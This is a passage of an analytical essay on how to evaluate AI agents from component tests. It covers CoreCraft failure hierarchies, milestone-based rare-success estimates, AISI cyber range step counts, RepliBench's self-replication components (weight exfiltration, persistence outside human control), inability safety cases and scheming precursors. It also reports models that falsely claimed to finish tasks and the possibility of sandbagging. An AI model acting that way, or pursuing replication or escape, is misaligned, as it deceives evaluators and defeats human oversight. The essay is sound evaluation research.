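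The other possibility is that "common sense" is a catch-all for failures that don't fit any other category. When Surge AI published a first version of the hierarchy in November 2025, it conceded that common-sense reasoning isn't cleanly defined. In one task, GPT-5 had to find customers who were likely to be gamers. It went through the August orders one day at a time instead of looking up the gaming products and searching for orders that contained them. Ritchie and colleagues classify this as a common-sense failure, though it looks a lot like bad planning. If Nova 1 Pro had done the same thing, they might well have labeled it a planning failure.

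### Diagnosis without the ladder

Ritchie and colleagues write that model development "is not strictly linear" and that the five capabilities overlap, reinforce one another and develop in parallel. Even the best models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools, which Surge AI's first version compared to a good golfer missing an easy putt. Ritchie and colleagues recommend using the hierarchy to diagnose where a model's progress is solid and where it still needs work on the foundations.

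Surge AI argues that a developer whose model keeps filling in the wrong arguments can train it on more examples of tool calls, while a model that misses what a customer means probably needs broader training. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the order of the levels, and an unordered list of five kinds of error would support it equally well. Surge AI also suggests that developers train the lower levels before the higher ones. That suggestion does depend on the order, and failed runs provide the least support for it.

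The diagnosis is also limited because fixing the errors that end a model's runs early may only expose later ones, as with the finance model whose failed searches hid its weak arithmetic. Ritchie and colleagues take the rise from Nova 1 Pro's 4% to Nova 2 Pro's 27% as a sign that targeted training can close gaps at the lower levels. They may be right, but an end-to-end score can't show which level improved.

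### Later results on CoreCraft

A month later, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a newer set of tasks, where a model passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, which had scored 61% in January, scored 29.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 30.8%. GPT-5.2's lower score is not evidence of a decline, since the tasks had changed.

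The failures are more informative than the scores, because several of the best models' failures belong in the middle of the hierarchy. In one task that Surge AI described in February, the model had to find out which of four motherboards had sold best, using a search tool that returned at most ten orders at a time. GPT-5.2 got ten results for each motherboard, decided that the tools couldn't answer the question and suggested asking a product manager for a report. Claude Opus 4.6 kept searching for older orders until there were none left.

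On another task, it was Opus 4.6 that didn't adapt. It searched the company's help articles six times with phrases such as "cooling fan not starting" and found nothing. Searching for just "cooling" would have found a relevant guide, but Opus never tried a query that simple. So the same model changed its approach when a search returned too many results but not when it returned none. Adaptability may be several abilities, in which case a model has no single position on that level.

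Scores have risen quickly since. In spring 2026, the top entry on Surge AI's *Leaderboards* was GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, with 42.6%. By late 2026, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon at 77.4%. These scores are directly comparable only if Surge kept the tasks the same. Ritchie and colleagues had described common sense as the limit for frontier models. The leaderboard doesn't break scores down by level, so the models may have improved at common sense, or they may have stopped making the kind of search errors that Opus 4.6 made.

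In August 2026, Surge AI wrote that "floor" and "ceiling" capabilities don't necessarily improve together, since models that solve research-level mathematics still lose track of an instruction halfway through a task. It now counts keeping the context as a floor capability, along with using the right tool. In its January hierarchy, staying anchored to the context was called groundedness and was the fourth of five levels.

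### What isolated tests would add

An evaluator could test each level separately with material that CoreCraft already contains.

- For tool use, name the tool, supply the values and check whether the model puts them in the right arguments.
- For planning, describe the tools and ask for the sequence of calls, without running any.
- For adaptability, start the model just after the empty search for "Vortex Labs" and see what it does next.
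- For groundedness, hand it a long and faultless record of a run in progress, and check whether its next search uses the right year.
- For common sense, show it the parent's ticket and ask whether this is a return.

Testing common sense separately would be most useful for the weakest models. Nova 1 Pro completed so few tasks that its runs contain almost no information about its common sense. If it could classify tickets about as well as GPT-5 when given them directly, a lack of common sense was not what held it back. It would then be better at a higher level of the hierarchy than at lower ones, which whole runs could not reveal. If it did much worse, the order of the levels would at least match their difficulty for that model. Finding out whether one level is a prerequisite for another would still require a training experiment.

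Some results of this kind exist for tool use. Mehta and colleagues tested GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model makes the right tool call for a short request. GLM got 91.5% of the simple calls right but passed only 25.4% of CoreCraft tasks. Tool use could still account for a large part of the CoreCraft failures, because a task can take many calls. At 91.5% per call, a run of ten calls would be free of mistakes only 41% of the time if the errors were independent, so we can't conclude from these scores that the failures come from higher-level abilities.

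Training didn't settle the question either. After GLM trained on 1,000 whole CoreCraft tasks, its pass rate on other CoreCraft tasks rose to 36.8%. Mehta and colleagues saw the largest improvement in how it carried out multi-step work, which sounds like planning. But its error rate on requests that require several tool calls at once also halved, from 9% to 4.5%. Tool use is also not a single ability. T-Eval, a 2024 benchmark that Mehta and colleagues cite, divides it into six processes and tests each one.

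## Google DeepMind's milestones: multiplying the success rates of stages

The estimate for a run of ten tool calls multiplies one success rate by itself, which assumes that the calls succeed or fail independently. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind measured a separate success rate for each stage of a task, with the earlier stages already complete. They then multiplied these rates, without needing to assume that the stages were independent.

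In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models, now long out of date, on tasks such as acquiring resources, which would be worrying if an AI agent could do them alone. An agent's success rate on such a task may be too low to observe. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, an evaluator will need an average of 100,000 runs to see one success, and each run may take hours.

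An evaluator who sees an agent fail ten runs can hardly tell whether its true success rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. All ten runs would fail about 90% of the time at the first rate, and almost certainly at the second. The difference matters because someone who ran the agent a thousand times would almost certainly succeed at least once at the first rate, but almost certainly not at the second.

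### How the method works

Phuong and colleagues first run the whole task several times, and if any run succeeds, they use the observed rate. If none does, they turn to *milestones*, which are stages that mark partial progress:

1. Divide the task into stages that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. For each stage, set the agent up as though it had already passed all the earlier ones.
3. Run it from there several times and record the share of trials in which it passes the stage.
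4. Multiply the shares.

As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given that the agent has passed",

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stages 1 to n − 1)

If the agent can't finish the task without passing every stage in this order, the formula is exact, and the only errors are in the estimated rates. (Phuong and colleagues also calculate a range around the product, using Bayesian statistics.)

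Each rate in the formula is conditional on success at the earlier stages, so it can differ greatly from the success rate for the same skill measured separately. In the finance example, Model C has separate rates of 60% for searching and 60% for calculating, which multiply to 36%. But whenever C's search succeeds, its calculation does too, so the conditional rate for calculating is 100%. The product is then 60%, which is C's actual end-to-end score.

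Starting the agent partway through the task doesn't guarantee the right conditional rate. If the evaluator gives C the right figures for all 100 questions, C gets 60% of the sums right, and multiplying the stages' success rates gives 36% again. The conditional rate should count only the questions where C would have found the figures itself. Phuong and colleagues started the later stages from solutions that people had written, and an agent may do better or worse starting from those than from its own work.

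### The gain in precision

Suppose a task has two stages and an agent passes each 1 time in 20, so its true success rate on the whole task is 1 in 400. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. One success would give an estimate of 1%, four times the true rate. About 95 of the runs will fail at the first stage, so only about five will provide any information about the second.

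With the milestone method, the evaluator runs 100 trials of each stage, which costs about as much as 100 whole runs if each stage is half the work. Five passes at each stage would be a typical result, and it gives exactly 1 in 400. The variances of the two estimates are

- whole runs: 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100 ≈ 0.0000249
- two stages: (0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100)² − 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0000026

so the milestone estimate has about 9.6 times less variance. Researchers in the MATS programme, which trains people to do AI safety research, got 9.5 when they simulated the two procedures ten million times. They also found that the advantage grows as success becomes rarer, and that most of it comes from the first split. Eight stages are nearly as good as sixteen.

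The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of milestones. To run 100 trials of only the first stage, the evaluator has to recognise when an agent has failed and stop the trial. An evaluator who can do that can also stop full runs when they fail at the first stage, which would allow about 190 full runs for the same money. This reduces the advantage of milestones to about five times, which is still worth having.

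### Testing the product against whole runs

The same MATS researchers tested whether the product of the stages' success rates matches how often agents complete the whole task. They built ten tasks in which each stage used the result of the one before, such as writing a script and feeding its output into two more. They ran each stage and each whole task 100 times, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o but with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for some easier tasks. To avoid the problem with human-written solutions, they started later stages from one of the agent's own successful attempts, chosen at random, whenever there were any.

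The researchers first counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted the right result for every stage, in order. They then repeated the experiment and judged each run only by its final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Whole runs, order enforced | Whole runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% |
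| Calculate a very long running time | 18% (23%) | 20% | 25% |
| Chain three scripts | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% |
| Deduce who gave no present | 32% (40%) | 38% | 48% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse a sales file | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |

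With the order enforced, the observed rate fell inside the 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven of the ten, and all seven estimates were too low.

Seven out of ten slightly overstates the problem, because the success rate observed over 100 runs is also an estimate. Two of the seven missed by two percentage points or less. But sampling error can't explain the gas task, where the estimate was 56% and the agent got the right answer in 91% of runs.

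The product comes out too low because agents can reach the right answer without passing the listed stages as listed:

- Some stages can come in another order. One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks listed signing up for a data service before installing a piece of software, though an agent could do either first.
- Agents can skip some stages, or get past them by luck.
- Some agents take a route that nobody planned for. In the running-time task, the MATS researchers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, and the model worked in marathons per hour.
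- An agent may pass a stage without the grader noticing, for instance because it forgets to submit the result or guesses the output of a program without running it.

Lucky guesses alone can raise the true success rate well above the product of the stage rates. Suppose an agent solves stage one of a task 10% of the time and, once it has the result, completes the rest 50% of the time. The product is 5%. But if the result of stage one is one of twelve names, and an agent that hasn't solved it guesses, then the 90% of runs that fail stage one produce the right name 1 time in 12, which adds 7.5%. In total, 17.5% of runs continue with the right name and half of those finish, so the true rate is 8.75%. The product misses more than two-fifths of the successes, even though both stage rates were measured perfectly.

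In this case the necessity assumption fails, and the estimate understates the agent's capability. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should worry more about this error than about an overestimate.

### Where the trials start

With the order enforced, only the first task in the table missed its interval. The agent passed that task's first stage in only 7 of 100 trials, and all seven solutions were poor. Trials of the second stage that started from those solutions nearly all failed, so the estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1%, compared with 1% observed in whole runs. When the MATS researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

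That 1% is a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with either estimate. If the true rate were 4.3%, 100 runs would produce one success or none about 7% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, they would produce at least one about 10% of the time. The gap between the estimates is more informative, because they differ about fortyfold even though the researchers changed only the work that the agent inherited.

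The MATS researchers concluded that nobody should rely on the milestone method for critical decisions about realistic tasks. They made an exception for the few tasks whose steps have only one sensible order, such as downloading a program, creating an account in it and generating an address from that account. Many tasks have no such order. For example, someone repairing a program with several unrelated bugs can fix them in any order. Phuong and colleagues themselves found it hard to define milestones for one of their tasks.

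I would give the nine-out-of-ten agreement in the order-enforced test less weight than it seems to deserve, because nine of the tasks had success rates of 20% or more.

The method is meant for successes too rare to observe, but only one task in the test had successes nearly that rare. Checking the method properly at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would take many thousands of whole runs, which milestones are meant to avoid.

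### When every trial fails

Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten trials of each. The product of the observed rates is zero, but forty failures don't prove that success is impossible. If the agent's true success rate were 8.8% at every stage, it would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty trials. The 97.5% upper confidence bound on its success rate for the whole task is therefore 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 1 in 17,000.

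Forty failed runs of the whole task would rule out only success rates above 8.8% at the same confidence. The "1 in 17,000" figure is therefore so low almost entirely because it assumes that the agent has to pass all four stages in turn, rather than because of the failures.

The figure also assumes no retries. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts at individual stages an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the stages it has already passed. An agent that can save its work is therefore much more dangerous than one that can't, even if their test records are identical.

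These limits hold only if the agent can't skip a stage or take another route, and if its chance of passing a stage in real use is never higher than in the tests, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't check the last condition. They give an extreme example in which something fixed at the start determines whether an agent's attempts all succeed or all fail. If one start in ten leads to success, the agent will pass each of two stages in 10% of fresh trials, which gives a product of 1%, but it will finish the whole task 10% of the time.

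Phuong and colleagues had another fallback for a stage that no trial passed. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the action ranked i divides the estimate by i(i + 1), which is 2 for the first action, 6 for the second and 12 for the third.

This method halves even a perfect agent's estimated success rate at every step, so ten trivial steps bring the estimate below 1 in 1,000. In the MATS test, the agent that repeatedly doubled a number succeeded in 96% of whole runs, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. The MATS researchers suggested that the expert should instead count how many of the proposed actions make progress, which in effect turns every step into a milestone. The estimate was then 98% for the doubling task, but only 24% for the gas task, where the agent succeeded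 58% of the time even with the order enforced.

### Averaging over a tree

A benchmark can also divide a task into parts without restarting the agent at each one. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. Each paper has a tree of requirements, written with the help of one of its authors. The top requirement is to replicate the paper's main contributions, and it branches into each contribution and then into finer details. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

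The agent makes one attempt at the whole paper, and a language model marks each of these final requirements as passed or failed. Each branch's score is then the weighted average of the scores below it, up to the top of the tree. The weights reflect each requirement's importance, which may have little to do with its difficulty.

Each final requirement checks one of three things: that the agent wrote the right code, that the code ran, or that the results match the paper. Consider an attempt that scores 1 for code, 1 for running it and 0 for results. With equal weights, the average is 67%, while the product is zero. Zero is the right score for whether the agent replicated the result, and 67% is a reasonable estimate of how much of the work it did, though the average would be 50% if the results counted double. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that matching the results is replication by definition.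 They included the other two types to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

A score of 67% therefore does not estimate how often an agent succeeds. An agent could average 67% by replicating the paper perfectly on two attempts out of three and submitting nothing on the third, or by scoring 67% on every attempt and never fully replicating it.

The tree also does not isolate the parts, since one mistake can fail many requirements. An agent that writes excellent code but forgets the script that runs it gets zero for every requirement about running the code or matching the results. In a milestone trial, evaluators would supply a working script and observe how the agent did from there.

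Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, but its scores were a weak predictor of the full scores. For OpenAI's o1, the correlation was 0.48, so the code scores accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full scores, even though the full scores include requirements about code. The best agent in early 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% on the full benchmark, but that result is now outdated.

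### Counting steps in long sequences

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports partial progress more simply. Its simulated network "The Last Ones" requires a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has a model attempt the sequence from the start, usually ten times, and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that completed all 32.

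In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the sequence. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps but never completing the sequence. An end-to-end score would have rated Opus 4.6 the same as models that completed very few steps.

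The average should appear alongside the number of complete runs, though. If Mythos completed all 32 steps in three runs and averaged 22 over ten, its other seven runs averaged about 18. A small difference in the average can also accompany a more important difference in outcome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 an average of 17 steps, only one more than Opus 4.6, but Kimi finished the sequence once. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in 6 and 7 attempts out of 10.

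Step counts also leave the cause of a failure open. GLM-5.2, an open model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that such a stall may mean the model lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain planning and execution over a long task. A milestone trial could help distinguish the two by starting GLM at the next step, with the earlier steps done and only a short history to keep track of. If GLM passed, it would have the skill, and the length of the task would be the more likely problem.

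Long runs may be part of the problem. On short tasks that test specific skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older than it, but on the long sequence it matched one almost seven months older. AISI has far fewer long sequences than short tasks, though, and treats the long-sequence comparison as weaker evidence.

Early failures can hide later abilities here, as they did in CoreCraft. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second sequence, which focused on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability with industrial equipment. A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had completed the sequence in 3 of 10 attempts.

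A fixed list of steps makes less sense when the designers don't know the route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network in which the designers hadn't deliberately planted a route. With their cyber safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Milestones are unnecessary for the Astra models, whose success is easy to observe. Milestones would be more useful for Sol, but an evaluator would have to choose a route for it, and designers can easily overlook one, as the Astra runs showed.

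AISI plans to divide the task more coarsely. A configuration error had given the models more access at the start than the designers intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. The second test will give a conditional success rate like those Phuong and colleagues multiplied, provided the foothold resembles one a model could have gained itself.

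## RepliBench: component tests as evidence that a system cannot do the whole

Phuong and colleagues wanted to estimate how often an agent would finish a dangerous task. A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need that estimate. If the task requires a certain component capability and the model clearly lacks it, the developer can argue that the model can't do the task, however good it is at everything else.

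In April 2025, AISI published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), a benchmark for this kind of argument. It tests models on the parts of *autonomous replication*, in which an AI agent makes copies of itself that spread across the internet outside human control.

### Four domains and 86 tasks

The researchers adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. Engineers start from an accident, ask what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeat the question for each answer until they reach events simple enough to check. This is much like Gagné's procedure for building a learning hierarchy, except that nobody wants the learner to reach the top. Starting from replication, AISI arrived at four domains:

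- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power
- replicating onto compute, which means getting working copies to run on new machines
- persistence, which means keeping those copies running and out of human control for long periods

Further splitting produced 20 task families containing 86 tasks. AISI ran them in a sealed-off environment and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where possible. AISI's announcement of *RepliBench* lists a realistic end-to-end test as future work, because the complexity of real-world systems makes them hard to imitate. Every model of early 2025 would probably have scored zero on such a test anyway.

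### The scores

Black and colleagues tested five frontier models. The best was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent,

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

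which exceeds 50% once p is above 6.7%. AISI wrote that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the core subtasks, but a pass@10 of 50% is no evidence of that. An agent that fails 13 attempts out of 14 would clear the bar. The measure makes more sense as a warning, since an agent outside human control may be able to keep trying. It exaggerates the danger wherever one failed attempt would get the agent caught.

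The models did well at obtaining computing power but badly at replicating onto it and persisting there. All of them failed a simulated identity check like those banks require, although AISI expected scores on this task to rise soon because image generators had improved since the tests. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models, which AISI didn't name, had exceeded 60%. These are average success rates, so they are not comparable with the pass@10 scores.

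The rise is striking, but an average is the wrong measure for arguing that a model can't replicate. A model could average 60% by doing fairly well at everything, or by always succeeding at some necessary components and always failing at others. Only in the second case could a developer argue that it can't replicate. In the more useful breakdown by domain, the top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled with persistence and replication onto new machines.

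As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results, but other researchers had tested the whole replication process in controlled settings. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a study in which Claude Opus models completed the process more than 80% of the time in some scenarios, though outside experts thought it was too soon to panic.

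Anthropic's researchers reported similar progress in October. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), the simplification included removing some security steps. The April 2025 conclusion therefore no longer describes the best models, although nobody has shown that they could replicate against realistic defences.

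### What one failure can prove

An argument that a system cannot replicate needs the necessity assumption but not the composition assumption, and AISI makes only the necessity assumption. It says that, under the model of replication it is considering, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", but that passing every task would not guarantee that a model could replicate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a perfect score wouldn't mean a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

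The argument also works with probabilities. If the whole requires every component, then

P(whole) ≤ the smallest of P(component 1), …, P(component n)

An agent that completes four necessary components 90%, 80%, 70% and 5% of the time can finish the whole at most 5% of the time. This bound doesn't require a fixed order or conditional rates, as multiplying the success rates of stages does. But each rate has to reflect the number of attempts the agent would get in reality. If it can make ten independent attempts at the hardest component, its chance of completing that component rises to 40%, and so does the bound.

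Developers can use such results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an inability argument would work for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm and starts with the easiest, reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. For each, the developer chooses test tasks and shows that the model scores below a threshold.

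Each step in the template has a side-claim, for example that the list of harms is complete or that a model that fails the test tasks cannot cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, including that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model happens to be bad at. An inability argument needs only one failure, and an evaluator who tries many tasks can usually find one, so the argument always depends on whether the failed task is necessary for causing the harm.

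### Whether the components are necessary

In a fault tree, an event joined to its branches by an "and" requires all of them, while an event joined by an "or" requires only one. RepliBench's four domains seem to be joined by an "and". Its 20 task families can't all be joined that way, because several are different ways of getting resources. An agent that fails a bank's identity check, for example, may be able to do without a bank. AISI's statement about performing "all these tasks" is therefore too strong if it applies to individual tasks, though it is more plausible for whole domains.

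Even the domains depend on a *threat model*, an account of who or what might cause harm and by what route. RepliBench includes tasks in which the agent must get a model's weights out of a protected environment. This step is an obstacle for a model whose weights a company keeps secret, but not for an open one like GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

In another example, Zhou and Freeman studied replication across cheap household devices connected to the internet, where an agent would not need to rent a data centre's computers. The identity check would not have been an obstacle on this route, even though a developer in 2025 might have cited a model's failure to pass it as proof that the model couldn't replicate.

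Weak tools can also make a model appear to lack a component capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of one type of task in a benchmark. After other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% of those tasks at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may underestimate what models can do, since it often can't train the models further and doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use.

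Some RepliBench failures don't look like inability. Models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. A refusal counts as a failure in the score, but it reflects the model's training rather than its skill, and the model might still be able to do the task if someone trained the refusals away.

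Deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, would be harder to notice. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose. This search would not have detected a model that sandbagged without writing out its plan.

### A conditional argument

A defender of inability arguments can accept all of this. AISI claims only that a failure counts as evidence of inability under a stated model of replication, and evaluators can change the model when someone finds another way to replicate. Goemans and colleagues would require developers to monitor for new kinds of attack and to have written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the system offline. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes similar practice in established industries, where engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development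 until they retire the system.

The reply is good for a model that stays on its developer's servers. If a new route appears, the developer can test for it then and restrict the model if necessary. But nobody can withdraw an open model after people have downloaded it, as Goemans and colleagues point out, so a revised argument may come too late to prevent harm. An inability argument for an open model has to cover routes and improvements in tools that don't exist yet. The model that Zhou and Freeman name as capable of the whole process in their simplified tests, GLM-5.2, is open.

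Revising an argument also requires knowing its assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers state and justify their assumptions about threats, test tasks and how well the tests bring out a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, and that development should halt where they aren't well justified.

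### Successes as a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue more broadly that test results set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but no upper bound. A system that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails may have succeeded with different prompts, different tools or more computing power. On this reading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is "at least 15 of 20 families", and its results on the other five don't establish that it was harmless.

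RepliBench adds that a system might pick up a missing capability during the task, from information it comes across. A system that narrowly fails every component test could then still complete the whole task.

This argument is convincing when a model fails by a small margin, but less so when it fails by a large one. If several skilled teams spend months on a model and never get it past the first step of an easy version, that is good evidence of inability, though not proof. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument for human misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. They think autonomous systems are different, because a system might use abilities that no human evaluator has managed to bring out. Inability arguments are therefore most reliable for the models people worry about least, those far below the threshold.

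### Ranking precursors to give early warning

Component tests could also show that a dangerous capability is approaching. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers break each dangerous capability into *precursory capabilities*, the simpler skills it requires. Developers would then group these into zones by how close they come to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Whenever internal tests first detected a precursor, the developer would tell a government AI safety institute before releasing the model. The institutes would share warnings with one another and more strictly protect information about capabilities in zones nearer the red line.

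The proposal addresses a real delay. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report on the model in August.

Pistillo and Stix illustrate the zones with scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers didn't intend. The lowest zone includes the system's ability to reason about itself. Higher up, the system can reason that others might constrain it, and then that it needs to undermine their oversight. Near the top, it can pursue goals covertly under strong oversight. They offer this list only as an example and recommend that researchers map the causal links between the entries.

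Testing for a supposed precursor skill gives early warning only if models acquire that skill before the later capability. To check the order, an evaluator would have to test many models, or successive versions of one model, on both. As in the addition study, the evidence would come from models that pass only one of the two tests. If the order is right, hardly any models should pass only the test for the later capability.

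Even a perfect record could reflect only the order in which developers train the two skills. To rule that out, researchers would need a training experiment like the one for school skills, which they could run on harmless skills with a similar structure.

Even a true prerequisite may give no useful warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the precursor and the dangerous capability might appear together, for instance if one improvement in training produces both. The two capabilities might also appear so close together that no test falls between them. If a developer tests every six months and the dangerous capability arrives two months after its precursor, the chance of a test falling in the gap is one in three, assuming random timing. The evaluator therefore needs to know how long the gap usually lasts, as well as which skill comes first.

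Very basic precursors have the opposite problem. A system must be able to achieve goals in order to scheme, but also to do ordinary tasks such as booking a flight, so an institute would learn almost nothing from a warning that a system has this ability.

On average, models do best at RepliBench's tasks for obtaining resources and worst at those for persistence, but these averages can't show that models acquire the two abilities in that order. An agent that can't earn any money might still be able to keep a copy running on a machine that somebody gave it. AISI would need to establish the order before using success at obtaining resources as a warning about persistence.

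## Two-step questions: passing both steps and failing the whole

The smaller models that Zhou and Freeman tested could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. Researchers have studied this kind of failure mostly on two-step questions, because each step is easy to test separately. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model has to know that John Boyne wrote the book and that Boyne was born in 1971. Some models give both facts correctly when asked for each separately but still get the combined question wrong.

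The *composition gap* measures how often this happens. It is a failure rate, calculated only over the cases where the model passes every step alone:

composition gap = P(whole fails | every step passes alone) = (cases where every step passes alone but the whole fails) / (cases where every step passes alone)

If the composition assumption held, the gap would be zero. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A hypothetical model's results on 100 two-step questions show how the measure works.

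| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right alone | 50 | 30 |
| At least one step wrong alone | 6 | 14 |

The model passes both steps of 80 questions but fails 30 of those questions as a whole, so the gap is 30/80, or 37.5%. Some researchers instead subtract the 56 whole questions the model gets right from the 80 where it passes both steps, and report a difference of 24 points. The difference is 24 rather than 30 because the model also gets six whole questions right without passing both steps, perhaps by guessing, and those six successes cancel six of the failures. A model that often fails to combine steps could therefore show no gap by subtraction if it gets enough other questions right by luck.

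### Mixing common sense and arithmetic

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the subtraction. Each question in the benchmark needs one common-sense choice and then one piece of arithmetic. In one question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all the electrical items have to go in a weatherproof cabinet. The question asks how many items that is, and the answer is 5. To test the common-sense step alone, the researchers remove the numbers and ask which items go in the cabinet. To test the arithmetic alone, they name the drill, the cords and the blower and ask for the total.

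Sixteen models, with 3 to 141 billion parameters, answered both steps correctly when asked separately for 80% of the questions on average, but answered only 51% of the whole questions correctly, a gap of 29 points. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model had passed both steps. These figures imply that when models passed both steps, they still failed the whole question somewhat over 40% of the time.

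People did not find the whole questions harder than the steps. Forty-five crowdworkers answered 82.8% of the whole questions correctly, and they answered both steps correctly for 78.9% of the questions. But Alazraki and colleagues never gave the same person a whole question and one of its steps, because the first answer could have given away the second. The human figures therefore compare groups of people and can't be used to calculate a conditional gap.

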